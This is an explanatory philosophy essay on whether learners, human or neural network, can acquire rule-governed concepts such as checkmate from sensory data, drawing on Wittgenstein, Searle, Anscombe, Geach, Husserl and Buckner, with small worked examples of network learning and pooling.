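# Rule-governed concepts, sensory learning and whether neural networks understand

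## What it means to grasp a concept, associate or follow a rule

A rule-governed concept is one whose correct use depends on rules about what counts, what is allowed or what is owed. Checkmate is the usual example. A chess position is checkmate when an enemy piece attacks a player's king and the player has no legal move that ends the attack, so nobody could explain checkmate without the rules for how the pieces move. Referee and corkscrew are less clear-cut examples. A referee is someone whose decisions the players must accept, and a corkscrew is a thing for drawing corks, whatever it looks like. Philosophers disagree about how anyone acquires such concepts, and the disagreement now extends to artificial neural networks, computer systems that learn from examples. According to one argument, such a system can learn what tends to accompany checkmate but can never grasp what checkmate is.

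Suppose a child sits beside a table at a chess club every evening for a year, without lessons, while a camera and a microphone above the table feed the same games to a neural network. By the end of the year, the child says "checkmate" and the network prints it, both at the right moments. It is still an open question whether the child and the network have the same thing in common with the players.

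### Concepts and the tracking of instances

Most cognitive scientists take a concept to be a mental representation, an item in the thinker's head that stands for something and combines with other such items to form thoughts. Margolis and Laurence (2023) describe two alternatives in *Concepts*. Some philosophers identify concepts with abstract objects, roughly the meanings of words. Others, whose doubts about mental representations go back to Ludwig Wittgenstein, say that a concept is an ability. Having the concept cat, for example, might mean being able to tell cats from other things and to draw certain inferences about cats.

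Philosophers who take concepts to be mental representations argue that only recombinable parts could explain how people think an unlimited number of different thoughts. Those who take concepts to be abilities reply that appealing to representations leads to a regress. Michael Dummett argued that if a picture comes to mind when someone hears "checkmate", we still have to explain what makes it a picture of checkmate, just as we had to explain what makes the word mean checkmate.

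The choice affects how one would look for the concept in a network. On the first view, an investigator would look inside the network for a state that stands for checkmate, while on the ability view she would test what the network can do. Margolis and Laurence report an example from Daniel Dennett that makes the first search seem less decisive. It can make sense to describe a chess computer as thinking it good to get the queen out early, even though its program contains no representation with that content.

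On both views, being able to sort things is not enough for having a concept. English speakers hear a sharp boundary between the sounds /r/ and /l/ and sort syllables accordingly, but the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out that they can do this without any representation of /r/ that they could use in deliberate thought. A thinker must also be able to recombine a concept with others. Gareth Evans called his version of this requirement the generality constraint: someone who can think that Anna is tall and that the dog is hungry must also be able to think that the dog is tall. The child at the club meets it if she can think that her brother has never given checkmate, or that it would have been checkmate but for the bishop. She can think this with no board in sight, and *Concepts at the Interface* (Shea, 2024) treats such offline thinking as the central use of concepts. The network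 at the club can only print one word or withhold it, but its builders could have given it more outputs, so this limitation doesn't show what networks in general can do.

People can also grasp a concept to different degrees. Shea mentions a five-year-old who has not understood that you never reach zero, however often you divide a number. Such a child might still get every sum on a worksheet right.

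Now suppose the girl calls "checkmate" at a stalemate, where the player to move has no legal move but nothing attacks the king. We would naturally say that she has misapplied the concept checkmate. We could also say that she has correctly applied some other concept that covers both kinds of position, and her past calls may fit either description. (Saul Kripke built a sceptical paradox on a choice of this kind, using a deviant form of addition he named quus.) Ordinary talk of concepts assumes that the first description can be true. For example, someone who believes that arthritis occurs in muscles is wrong about arthritis but can still be thinking about it.

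Association, by contrast, needs only a link between past cases and a response. Associative generalisation extends that response to new cases because of likeness or co-occurrence. In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein (1953) described a tribe of builders in which an adult points at a slab and says "slab", so that a child comes to associate the word with the thing. He accepted that this helps the child to understand the word, but only together with a particular training in what to do when someone calls it out. With a different training, the same pointing would have produced a different understanding. He compared the word to a brake lever, which is a lever only while it is connected to the rest of the mechanism.

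Pettit, in *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-Following*, draws the boundary in nearly the same place. Conditioning can make even a simple animal sensitive to the instances of a class, but becoming aware of the class itself takes more. Pettit traces this awareness to joint action and teaching, because creatures who learn from one another can recognise that when two of them sort the same item differently, at least one is not operating properly.

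### Describing, conforming and following

Ignoring air resistance, a dropped stone falls a distance proportional to the square of the time it has been falling. This formula describes the fall, and a stone cannot fall incorrectly. If a careful measurement disagreed with the formula, physicists would therefore look for a fault in the formula or the apparatus.

A toddler who pushes a bishop along a diagonal conforms to the rule for bishops, which she could have broken by pushing it another way. Conforming to a rule means only behaving as it requires, for whatever reason. An adult player who makes the same move is following the rule. He behaves as it requires because of the rule, and if he broke it, that would count as his own mistake.

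Boghossian (2012), in *Blind Rule-Following*, argues that conforming to a rule is neither necessary nor sufficient for following it. A chess player who moves a rook on the other side of the board because he hasn't noticed that his king is under attack breaks a rule he is still following, as does a player who sees the attack but whose hand slips. Conformity is not sufficient because any stretch of behaviour conforms to infinitely many rules, and it would be absurd to credit someone with following all of them. For example, someone who writes 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 under the rule "add 2" continues correctly with 12, but those five numbers conform equally well to rules on which 13 comes next (the series is from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality*, 2022).

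People can use a rule to assess what someone does even if that person isn't following it. In Boghossian's example, Nora has a hunch that the roulette ball will land on 36 and bets everything on it. Others can fault her belief as irrational without supposing that she was following any rule.

Boghossian's own account starts with a man who answers an email at once. The man is following the rule "answer any email that calls for an answer immediately" if that rule is his reason for replying. If a scientist had secretly programmed his brain to produce the reply, the rule would be part of the cause, since the scientist had it in mind, but the man would not be following it. Boghossian arrives at four conditions for following a rule. The person has somehow accepted the rule, he acts correctly relative to that acceptance when he does what the rule calls for, he acts as he does because he accepts it,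 and the rule makes sense of the act from his own point of view. The rule can be a bad one, as when a gambler bets on black after a run of reds. His fallacious rule makes sense of the bet to him but doesn't justify it.

On this account, a calculator meets the first three conditions but fails the fourth, because its programming explains its answers but it does not act for reasons. The club's network might qualify as following a rule in the same limited sense, provided that it has learned the rule for checkmate and not something else that gives the same answers on the games so far. A year of correct calls cannot establish that by itself. Boghossian also acknowledges a gap in the account. He goes on to argue that in the most basic cases accepting a rule cannot consist in having an intention, which leaves it unclear what acceptance is.

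Someone can grasp a rule without being able to state it. Wittgenstein imagined a person who learns board games only by watching, starting with simple ones and moving on to harder ones, without ever formulating a rule. An observer could still work out the rules from the play and tell mistakes from correct moves, because players behave in characteristic ways when they go wrong, as speakers do when they correct a slip of the tongue. If a player says "checkmate", notices that a knight can take the attacking piece, and says "no, wait", her correction is better evidence that she is following a rule than another correct call would have been.

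### Rules that create what they govern

A regulative rule governs an activity that would exist without it, as a speed limit governs driving, whereas a constitutive rule creates the activity it governs. In their introduction to a 2018 issue of Argumenta on constitutive rules, Giuseppe Lorini and Wojciech Żełaniec trace the idea to a 1923 lecture in Lwów by the Polish legal philosopher Czesław Znamierowski. He was already using chess as his example. Without its rules, there are no moves of the rook or the queen, only pieces of shaped wood changing places. The American philosopher John Searle made the distinction famous in the 1960s and gave it its present name. Constitutive rules also regulate, since the rule that creates the bishop's move forbids moving the bishop like a rook.

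Some of the rules of chess are permissions. In certain positions a player may castle, moving king and rook together. Boghossian points out that a command cannot express this rule, because "castle!" would make the move compulsory. An observer sees only that players castle in some of the positions where they could, and that frequency alone does not show whether castling is permitted or is a duty that players often neglect.

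A learner may also need more than the rules. Lorini and Żełaniec retell Hubert Schwyzer's 1969 thought experiment about the Ruritanians, whose priest enacts a chess game once a year to discover the will of the gods. If white mates black, the crops will flourish. The priest follows every rule of chess, and checkmate can occur, but nobody wins or loses. Lorini and Żełaniec conclude that the concepts of game and victory belong to a background that the rules of chess presuppose but do not define. The girl at the club has that background from tag and card games. A network given only board positions could identify checkmate perfectly in both settings, but it could not distinguish the priest's ritual from a game at the club.

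### How a network learns

A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes the standard way to train one on labelled pictures. Engineers turn each picture into numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel, and start the weights at random values. They feed in a picture, compare the output with the output they want, and adjust every weight slightly in the direction that would have brought the two closer. After repeating this many times with different pictures, they test the network on pictures that were not in the training set. They call good performance on these new pictures generalisation.

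The arithmetic is simple for a network that has only an input layer and an output layer, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* gives the formulas. The influence of one unit on another is the activity of the first multiplied by the weight between them. An input with activity 1 and a weight of 0.02 therefore contributes 0.02. The receiving unit adds up its contributions and converts the total into an activity of its own, often a value between 0 and 1. The weights then change by this rule:

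change in weight = learning rate × (desired output − actual output) × input activity

Suppose the board shows checkmate, so the desired output is 1, but the network outputs 0.3. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight from that input changes by 0.1 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.07 and rises from 0.02 to 0.09. If the position were not checkmate, the desired output would be 0, and the weight would change by −0.03 to −0.01.

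Two layers are too few for chess. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in 1969 that a two-layer network cannot learn even the pattern "one or the other but not both", and checkmate involves many such dependencies. The same pawn on the same square may trap its own king in one position and shield it from a rook in another, so no single weight for that pawn is right. Networks with intermediate layers can handle these cases. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made such networks practical to train in 1986 with backpropagation, a method that calculates how much each intermediate unit contributed to the error and adjusts its connections accordingly.

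Nobody states the rules of chess during this procedure, and the only standard of correctness is the label, which comes from outside the network. The finished network may still contain a rule. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proved in 1943 that units of this general kind, wired correctly, can compute logical operations such as "and", "or" and "not", and whether a fully specified position is checkmate is a finite, though enormous, logical question. So some setting of the weights in a large enough network gets every position right. It is uncertain whether training on examples finds such a setting, or one that gives the right answers on the examples but wrong answers on some other positions.

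### What the learner has to go on

"Sensory data" can mean very different things, and a good part of the dispute turns on which of them a learner has.

A photograph of a chessboard doesn't show the previous move, which can determine whether a position is checkmate. If a pawn is attacking the king, for example, it may matter whether that pawn has just advanced two squares, because an enemy pawn may then be able to capture it en passant, a special move available for one turn only. Video shows the previous move. Video with sound also records much of the players' behaviour, such as a hand drawing back from an illegal move, the opponent's objection, the handshake and the word "checkmate".

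A language model is a network trained to produce text. It learns from the ways words occur together, and its training text may well include the full rules of chess. If so, the model has had access to a statement of the rules, as a reader of a rulebook has, whether or not it understands them. An argument about learners who have only pictures therefore needs further premises to apply to language models. Many current systems take in text, images and sound together.

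Some learners also act and observe the results, such as having a move refused. A program that learns chess by playing against itself usually does so in a simulator that allows only legal moves, which means programmers have already written the rules into its environment.

The girl at the club has nearly all of this at once, and she can ask questions. Wittgenstein thought that even asking questions requires some prior knowledge. A learner can understand from "This is the king" how to use the piece only if she already knows what a piece in a game is, and so can connect the name to a role.

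The question is whether a learner that generalises from data of these kinds can follow a rule, such as the one for checkmate, or can only conform to it. Abstractionism is the theory that people form a concept by attending to a feature common to several experiences and ignoring the rest. Its opponents say that no collection of sensory images contains the rule, so a learner cannot acquire it by generalising over images. Concept empiricists, who hold that perception supplies the materials of every concept, and many connectionists, who explain thinking by networks with learned weights, reply that rules leave regularities in experience and that a good enough learner can extract them. On the symbolic view, thought requires structured symbols with variables that can stand for anything of a kind. Some connectionists accept this too and think that the brain's network implements the symbols. Kripke's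 sceptic denies that any fact about a learner, including the girl, settles which rule she is following. Philosophers who follow Wittgenstein's remarks on custom and training locate the rule in a shared practice, where people teach, correct and hold one another to account. They would ask whether the network under the camera has any part in what goes on at the table.

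## The argument that sensory images cannot yield rule-governed concepts

The following argument against learning rule-governed concepts from images combines ideas from several philosophers, most of whom wrote long before neural networks were advanced enough to be part of the debate.

1. To have a rule-governed concept is to know what counts as a correct application of it and what follows from one.
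2. A learner that generalises over sensory images arrives only at classes of things that look alike or occur together.
3. Things that look the same can differ in status, and things that look different can share it.
4. No likeness between things settles what anyone ought to do.
5. So a learner that only generalises over sensory images does not arrive at a rule-governed concept.

If a thing's appearance does not reliably indicate its status under the rules, a class based on appearance will include some wrong things and leave out some right ones. Even if the girl at the chess club had a class that contained exactly the checkmates, she might still not know that the game is over or that the mated player has lost.

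The first premise owes something to the philosopher Peter Geach, who compared having a concept to being able to play chess. *Are Sensory Concepts Learned by "Abstraction" from Experience?* (Sundström, 2018) quotes the comparison. A player can make a good move only if she can also carry out the lawful moves and captures of all the pieces. Similarly, a concept belongs to a set of capacities for judgement. Someone with the concept red can judge that a thing is red, that it is not red, or that something could be red and triangular.

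How much a person must know to have a concept is less clear. Sundström requires only that she be able to think about what the concept refers to, and by that standard a spectator who wonders whether she has just seen a checkmate already has the concept. Similarly, many Americans think about the president most days but could not explain how the Electoral College works. If the premise requires knowing every consequence of the rules, hardly anyone has the concept, but if a few are enough, the network at the club may have learned some of them, such as that no moves follow the word "checkmate". The argument seems to require at least that the learner can treat some applications of the concept as mistakes.

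An example in *The Psychology of Concepts* (Blunden, 2011) illustrates the second premise. A series of figures begins with a circle and approaches a square, with rounded corners of smaller and smaller radius. Psychologists could find the point at which people start to say "square", but a square has no rounded corners, however small. Checkmate is also all-or-nothing. A king with one legal escape is not checkmated, even if the position looks almost exactly like a mate.

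### The same look with a different status

The girl watches a man push a white rook from one end of the board to the other. He has made a move, perhaps a winning one, if a game is in progress and it is White's turn. The rook could travel along the same line after the game, as he puts the pieces away, but that would not be a move.

In *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955), John Rawls contrasted two conceptions of rules. On the summary conception, a rule condenses past decisions. Someone who has several times decided not to tell a dying person the truth about an illness might turn those decisions into a rule. We can describe the illness, the question and the answer without mentioning that rule, and people may set it aside when a case is unusual. On the practice conception, the rule comes first. Anyone can throw a ball, run or swing a piece of wood alone in a field, but without the rules of baseball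 there are no strikes or stolen bases to summarise. A batter who asked for a fourth strike because it would be best on this occasion would be joking, or would not have understood what he was doing.

Associative generalisation fits the summary conception well, since it starts from cases and extracts what they have in common. Rawls's argument doesn't show that it fails for practices, because he claimed that the rules of a practice are logically prior to its cases, not that people must learn the rules first. The girl watches real checkmates at a club where the rules of chess are already in force, so what she sees depends on the rules but not on her knowing them.

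Searle's *Human Social Reality and Language* gives constitutive rules the general form "X counts as Y in context C." In chess, a certain movement of the knight counts as a legal move, a certain legal move counts as check, and a certain kind of check counts as checkmate. People can also apply the formula to its own results, so that some noises count as a sentence, the sentence as a promise, the promise as a contract, and the contract as getting married. After a few such steps, one wedding may have very little physical likeness to another.

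A change of context can also cancel a status while the events in the foreground stay the same. In *On Brute Facts* (Anscombe, 1958), a customer orders potatoes, the grocer delivers them and sends a bill, and so the customer owes the grocer money. If they did all this while acting in an amateur film, the customer would owe nothing, even if the grocer didn't care about having the potatoes back and the customer later ate them.

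Anscombe calls the delivery a "brute fact" only relative to the debt. Leaving potatoes at a house is brute relative to supplying someone with potatoes, supplying them is brute relative to being owed for them, and the debt is brute relative to the fact that the customer is solvent. So the line between what a learner sees and what the rules add depends on the description one starts from. For example, someone who says that the film shows a man sending a bill, rather than a piece of paper, has already included some of what the rules add.

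Anscombe also thought that nobody could list in advance every circumstance that would cancel the debt, because one can always imagine a further circumstance that changes the significance of the last. Most of the time, we still know that we owe the grocer. She thought the way to indicate the range of facts that can make someone a debtor is to give a few diverse examples. This helps the argument's opponents more than it helps the argument, because if people convey what owing is through examples, then human learners have to go on from examples too.

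Inventions cannot be classified by appearance alone. The first corkscrew of a new design is an original and the thousandth off the production line is a copy because of their history, even though a customer could not tell them apart. Similarly, Blunden quotes the philosopher Ruth Millikan's remark that what makes something a dog is being born of a dog, whatever it resembles. Corkscrews also differ a great deal from one another. Some fold up like a penknife, while others have two arms that rise as the screw goes in. *Searle on Normativity and Institutional Metaphysics* (Butchard and D'Amico, 2018) reproduces a passage in which Searle makes a similar point about furniture, saying that chairs, tables and desks have no physical features in common that would bring them under a science of furniture.

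The corkscrew, however, is a weaker example than the rook. Searle distinguishes objects that work through their physical structure, such as a pocket knife, from those that work only because people collectively accept them as having a certain status, which he says have a "status function". A corkscrew is of the first kind, since no amount of agreement would enable a candle to draw a cork. Corkscrews therefore share an effect that a learner can see when she watches people use them. But to understand why one that snaps on its first bottle was a bad corkscrew rather than some other kind of object, she needs to know what it was for.

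Social roles depend entirely on acceptance. As Blunden says, a president holds office because voters elected him, not because he looks presidential. On election night, the two candidates may wear the same suit and stand in front of the same flags. Some things with a status have no appearance at all. Searle points out that most money now exists only as records on banks' computers, and that a corporation is not identical with its buildings or its staff.

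Searle also describes a status that arises without any established rule. A group of people make Sally their boss by getting into the habit of saying that they should consult her before deciding anything. Sally looks the same as before, but an observer can see that the others now wait for her, ask her and do as she says.

### From likeness to obligation

Anscombe's paper opens with a parody of David Hume. A customer tells the grocer that he must not jump from an "is" (he received an order, delivered potatoes and sent a bill) to an "owes". Anscombe answers that, in the context of our institutions, the debt consists in exactly those facts and no further one.

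Searle argued in *Speech Acts* (1969) that the fact that a person has promised to do something implies that, barring special circumstances, the person ought to do it. Butchard and D'Amico defend this inference, though they note that Searle's description of promising already contains normative terms, since people must accept that certain acts place someone under an obligation. If Anscombe and Searle are right, some facts settle what people ought to do, so the fourth premise has to be the narrower claim that likenesses don't settle it.

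The apple grade "Extra Fancy", once defined by the British Ministry of Agriculture and Fisheries, is a good test of the narrower claim. Suppose the criteria are colour, size and freedom from blemish. These are all visible, so an apple's appearance would determine its grade, and a network with a camera could sort the apples perfectly. Searle held that any apple that meets the criteria is Extra Fancy by definition. Butchard and D'Amico reply that it doesn't clearly follow that anyone ought to seek out such apples, and they doubt whether the ministry's term keeps its ordinary evaluative meaning. A network could identify which apples get the grade without representing the grade as a recommendation.

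What Searle calls direction of fit helps explain the gap. A statement is supposed to match the world, whereas an order is supposed to get the world to match it. A learner that has watched a hundred football matches might predict that a player who is shown a red card will leave the pitch. If a player refuses to go, the learner should change its prediction, but the rule still stands and the player should leave. Training a network usually involves only the first kind of correction, in which the prediction is changed to fit what happened.

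A learner could also come to predict that when a player refuses, the referee stops play, people shout and the league suspends the player. Anyone who relies on the fourth premise must hold that expecting trouble after a breach never amounts to knowing that it is a breach, however rich the expectations become. Neither the red card example nor the apple example establishes this.

### Geach on what nobody can abstract

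Geach's main target in *Mental Acts* (1957) was abstractionism, which he thought failed first of all for logical words. To abstract the concept "not", a learner would need experiences that share a feature for the word to name. But an empty chair is no more a picture of Anna's absence than of her brother's. Some abstractionists had suggested that logical concepts come from characteristic feelings, such as a feeling of hesitation for "or". Geach rejected this, and it is hard to see how it could work, since a player who says her king can go left or right needn't feel any hesitation.

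The concept of checkmate depends on "no" and "or", because a checkmated player has no legal way to move the king out of attack, block the line or capture the attacker. If a learner cannot get "no" and "or" from images, she cannot abstract checkmate from them either.

Numbers raise a different difficulty. *Identity and Cardinality*, an essay on Geach and the logician Gottlob Frege, quotes Geach's view that it makes no sense to count without counting some kind of thing. At the start of a game the table holds one chess set, two armies and thirty-two pieces, but it looks the same whichever of them one counts, so the number can't be a feature of how it looks. Geach also complained that abstractionists ignored what is distinctive about relations. When a rook attacks a king, the king does not attack the rook. But every picture of a rook attacking a king is also a picture of a king being attacked,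 so attending to what the pictures have in common won't separate the idea of attacking from the idea of being attacked.

These objections are strong against a theory on which attending to common features is the only way to form a concept, but weaker against a network. The units that McCulloch and Pitts described compute "not" and "or" because of how they are connected, without having extracted negation from a series of images. Geach could reply that computing a logical function falls far short of having a logical concept. That may be true, but he would need a separate argument for it, because his point about the missing sensory feature is no longer enough.

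Geach even denied that people learn the concept red from red things. In passages that Sundström quotes, he says that no amount of attending to red patches could teach someone to make the judgements we express with the word "red", since we use words like "black" and "cat" when nothing black and no cat is around. If someone did gain the ability after staring at red patches, Geach would still deny that they had learned it that way, just as a boy who came to know Latin through a brain operation would not have learned it from the surgeon.

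Sundström answers that this leaves open whether people *acquire* such concepts from experience, and he finds it very plausible that they do. Someone who sees a shade of blue for the first time can afterwards think that ripe tomatoes do not have that shade. This is the sort of judgement that impressed Geach, a negative one about things that need not be in view. Sundström restricts his claim to simple sensory concepts and leaves aside ones like carburettor, so it doesn't cover checkmate. But his distinction applies there too. One can deny that watching teaches anyone the rules, in a demanding sense of "teach", and still accept that a person might acquire the concept as a result of watching.

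### Husserl's regress of similarities

An older objection, from the German philosopher Edmund Husserl's *Logical Investigations* (1900–01), is meant to hold even when the members of a class look alike. It is easiest to follow with the example of a red triangle, a red square and a green triangle.

1. The abstractionist says that the concept red comes from grouping together things that are alike, so the red triangle goes with the red square.
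2. But the red triangle is also like the green triangle. Every object belongs to many groups of similar things, which Husserl called circles of similars.
3. The abstractionist therefore has to say what distinguishes the group for red from the group for triangle.
4. The obvious answer is that the members of the first group are alike in being red. But this mentions one and the same quality in every case, and a general idea of that quality is what the theory was supposed to explain.
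5. To avoid the circle, the abstractionist may say that the likenesses in the group are themselves alike. The likeness between the red triangle and the red square resembles the likeness between the red square and a red ball.
6. Likenesses resemble one another in many ways too, so the abstractionist has to say which resemblance matters this time, and the same question comes back at every further level.

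In 2023 the philosopher Jesse Lopes applied this regress argument to deep convolutional networks, which are neural networks designed to recognise images. Such a network passes small filters over a picture to detect simple patterns such as edges. Pooling layers then summarise neighbouring responses, discarding some detail, and later layers combine the summaries into larger patterns. Lopes accepts Cameron Buckner's view that pooling is a mechanism for the abstraction that the classical empiricists described, and concludes that Husserl's objection applies to the networks too.

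The main example is AlexNet, the network whose success at classifying photographs in 2012 set off the deep-learning boom. Its designers proposed treating two images as similar if they produced nearby patterns of activity in its last hidden layer, which represents each image as 4,096 numbers. Lopes argues that the network contains only similarities of similarities at every level, so it can represent something cat-like but never the kind *cat*. Lopes wants to add a second system with symbols and the logic needed for thoughts about "the same" and "every". Statistical learning would bring the mind close enough to a kind to activate the right symbol.

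A toy version with two numbers shows what is right about the objection. Let the first number stand for redness and the second for triangularity. The red triangle is then (1, 1), the red square (1, 0) and the green triangle (0, 1). The distance between two of them is the square root of the sum of the squared differences:

distance from red triangle to red square = √((1 − 1)² + (1 − 0)²) = 1

distance from red triangle to green triangle = √((1 − 0)² + (1 − 1)²) = 1

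In this numerical version of step 3 of the regress, both distances are 1, so we cannot tell from distance alone which resemblance belongs to the concept red.

However, networks do more than measure distances. Suppose a unit in the next layer has a weight of 1 on the first number and 0 on the second. It receives 1 from both red shapes and 0 from the green triangle. Training sets the weights, which determine which resemblance counts. We need the word "red" to describe what the unit responds to, but its response doesn't depend on the word, so no regress starts inside the network. This doesn't explain what makes the unit's activity *mean* red, and Husserl was asking about meaning. It does undermine the inference from his regress that a network could never sort things consistently in one respect.

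Whether similarity presupposes identity depends partly on what "similar" means. *Two Basic Senses of Resemblance* describes a sense in which two things resemble each other when one identical quality is present in both. Resemblance in this sense has no degrees, and Husserl is right by definition that it presupposes identity. But people also say that a bath at 40 degrees feels more like one at 38 than one at 20, though no two of these baths have exactly the same warmth. Husserl could rightly reply that the comparison is still about warmth throughout, but a thermometer can also restrict a comparison to warmth without having a concept of it.

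Bringing in identity may not solve the problem. Geach held that "the same", like a number word, is incomplete until we add a noun, as in "the same piece" or "the same move". *Identity and Cardinality* quotes him as calling this a truism, although many philosophers reject it. If he was right, a system that could represent sameness would still need kinds by which to compare things, and Lopes's second system would have to get those kinds from somewhere. The regress also can't be what sets rule-governed concepts apart, because if it worked, it would rule out learning *red* from similarities as much as *checkmate*.

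### How much an image contains

If "image" means a photograph, the third premise is very secure. A photograph of a hand on a rook could have been taken during a game or while someone was tidying up. A film covering the few minutes before and after would usually show which, because players take turns and press clocks, while someone tidying up puts the rook in a box. Anscombe says that a special context, where there is one, usually becomes apparent quite easily, though not always.

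A defender of the premise can always propose a longer deception, such as actors staging the whole evening at the club, including the arguments and the handshakes. But this would fool human onlookers too, and nobody would conclude that they lacked the concept of checkmate. Once the premise is about any finite stretch of evidence, it doesn't distinguish networks from people.

Searle points out that some utterances make something true by representing it as true, as when someone adjourns a meeting by saying that it is adjourned. Many statuses begin with such an utterance, which a microphone can record. He also holds that institutions depend on language, so a tribe could have a language without money or government, but not the reverse. A learner that cannot make sense of speech therefore misses much of what there is to observe.

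Defenders of the argument will say that a learner that only associates can't understand speech, and that it hears "you can't do that" as just another noise that tends to accompany a hand drawing back from the board. This reply depends entirely on the second premise, that generalising yields only classes of things that look alike or occur together, and that premise is hard to state. If "look alike" refers to surface resemblance between pictures, the premise is false of networks with several layers, which can give the same output for pictures with little in common and different outputs for two positions that differ by one pawn. If any shared property counts as being alike, the premise excludes nothing, because even checkmates all share the property of leaving the king with no legal escape.

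### What makes something a checkmate and what teaches it

The cases of the rook, the potatoes and the president concern what makes a thing the kind of thing it is, but the argument's conclusion concerns what a learner can grasp. Being born of a dog makes an animal a dog, yet children learn about dogs from animals that bark and have a certain shape. Blunden reports Millikan's view that such attributes are means of recognising a thing and do not constitute the concept of it. Citizens likewise learn who the president is from broadcasts and headlines, which are evidence of the election but not part of it. The same-look cases show that the concept president is not the concept of a certain look. To conclude that nobody could acquire the concept through looks, the argument needs a further premise, perhaps that learners can never acquire a concept whose content goes beyond their evidence.

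Jerry Fodor, the best-known modern defender of innate concepts, offered something close to that principle. In an experiment that Sundström describes, people see coloured shapes and have to work out which are "flurg". Suppose anything green or triangular is flurg. Fodor pointed out that the participants could test this hypothesis only if they could already think "green or triangular", so they learn a word but no new concept. By the same reasoning, if the girl works out what the players mean by "checkmate", she must already have been able to think of an attacked king with no legal move.

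But Fodor meant this argument to apply to every learner, so it does not support the idea that people can learn checkmate by observation while networks cannot. He also accepted that experience can trigger a simple concept, such as red, though he refused to call this learning. If testing a hypothesis requires already having the concepts in it, the girl must have acquired hers in some other way, and one would need a separate reason to think that no network could acquire them that way too.

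None of this shows that a learner who starts from appearances will get beyond them. Its concept of a president might remain a concept of people in dark suits who step out of motorcades. One would have to test it on cases where appearance and status differ, such as when a recount gives the office to the other candidate. Blunden mentions people who judge fruit by its size, colour and freedom from blemish, and so may buy irradiated, hormone-injected fruit of poor quality. They can discover their mistake because they wanted good fruit, and by "good" they meant more than those three features.

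## The empiricist and connectionist view that rules can be learned as regularities

Concept empiricists, who hold that perception supplies the materials of every concept, can agree that checkmate has no particular look. They think it can still be learned, because people who follow a rule behave differently from people who don't, and a learner with good general methods might infer the rule from that difference. Many connectionists think a neural network could do this too. Both groups must first explain how anyone gets from particular things to a general idea, a problem that arises even for simple shapes.

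### Locke's triangle and Hume's magical faculty

John Locke wrote in 1690 that it takes some effort to form the general idea of a triangle. The idea has to cover triangles with or without a right angle and with equal or unequal sides, and Locke described it as "all and none of these at once". George Berkeley replied that nobody can picture such a thing. He also doubted that two children have to combine "numberless inconsistencies" before they can talk about their sugar-plums.

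Berkeley and David Hume proposed that people reason with particular triangles instead. Someone proving a theorem thinks of one triangle, lets it stand for the rest, and uses only the fact that it has three sides. But she needs some way of knowing which features to ignore and whether her examples are varied enough. Hume attributed the choice of suitable examples to "a kind of magical faculty in the soul".

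In *Empiricism without Magic* (2018), Buckner argues that deep convolutional networks, which recognise images using filters and pooling layers, show how empiricism can do without magic. In a process he calls transformational abstraction, the network repeatedly transforms images so that members of one category, however different they look at first, end up with similar representations.

A picture with a single row of six pixels is enough to show the principle. Let 1 stand for bright and 0 for dark. Picture A has a bright line on the left, picture B has one on the right, and picture C is blank:

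A = (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0)
B = (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0)
C = (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)

The pixel-by-pixel distance from A to B is √2, or about 1.41, while the distance from A to C is only 1. By this measure, a line on the left is more like a blank picture than like a line on the right.

1. A filter moves along the row, subtracting each pixel from its right-hand neighbour and replacing any negative result with 0. It turns A into (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), B into (0, 0, 0, 1, 0) and C into five zeros. Each 1 marks a place where dark gives way to bright.
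2. A max-pooling unit passes on only the largest of the five values, which is 1 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. The position of the line has dropped out.
3. The distance between A and B is now 0, while the distance between A and C is still 1. The two lines belong together and the blank picture is on its own.
4. Later layers do the same to the output of earlier ones, combining edges into corners and corners into shapes.

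Vision researchers call differences such as position, size and angle nuisance variation. In a real network, training sets the filters, and pooling does the "leaving out" that the older empiricists never explained. Buckner borrows a comparison from the neuroscientist James DiCarlo and his colleagues, in which the pictures of two categories start out tangled together like two sheets of paper crumpled into one ball. The layers gradually unfold the sheets until a straight cut can separate them.

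On this account, Locke's general idea of a triangle is a region in the space of the network's final representations, not a picture. Every triangle falls somewhere in the region, but the region has no particular angles, which makes sense of Locke's phrase "all and none". To answer Hume's question about examples, Buckner suggests running the transformations backwards from a point in the region to a particular picture. Pooling discards some detail, so engineers have to add steps to fill it in, but by 2015 they had networks that could generate pictures of new chairs.

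Chairs are a harder test than triangles, because a chair looks very different from the front than from above. In a standard 2012 collection of photographs of twenty kinds of object, chairs were the hardest to recognise. Buckner reported that networks found them with 50 to 70% accuracy, which was impressive at the time.

Buckner notes that some patterns in the board game Go survive a small shift or rotation of the stones, so a network can treat the shift as nuisance variation. Recognizing checkmate, unlike recognizing a chair, depends on exact position, because moving one piece by one square often undoes the checkmate. A network that pooled away the exact squares would lose information it needs, although training can preserve position when it matters.

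Buckner also limits his claim to how a thinker comes to have a category, leaving aside the further notion of a concept that comes with objective standards of correctness. His account therefore addresses the objection that nobody can get from particular cases to a general idea, but it doesn't explain what would make the girl at the chess club wrong to call a stalemate "checkmate".

### Perceptual materials for abstract concepts

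The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou suggested that three line detectors joined to three corner detectors could represent a triangle in general. His proposal for concepts like truth was bolder. In *Perceptual Symbol Systems* (1999), he argued that we think about something by simulating it, partly re-creating the states of perception, action and feeling that go with it. Suppose someone tells the girl that there is a rook in the corner. She simulates a board with a rook in the corner, looks at the real board and compares the two. Her concept of truth comes from the whole episode, including the experience of finding a match, and her concept of falsity comes from episodes where the match fails. For "or", she would simulate one possibility and then the other.

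Barsalou's account answers Peter Geach better than the suggestion that "or" names a feeling of hesitation. Geach was right that no picture shows negation, but a learner can compare a picture with what she sees and register a mismatch. Her grasp of negation then depends on the act of comparing, which she doesn't perceive. An empiricist who accepts this account must therefore say that people are born able to compare and combine perceptual materials. Few modern empiricists would object, since a mind with no abilities at all would learn nothing. Logical validity is harder for empiricists to explain, because a valid argument stays valid whatever its terms stand for. Buckner leaves open whether a convolutional network could learn to recognise validity unaided, and suggests that it might need extra components for forming hypotheses or for expressing "all" and "some".

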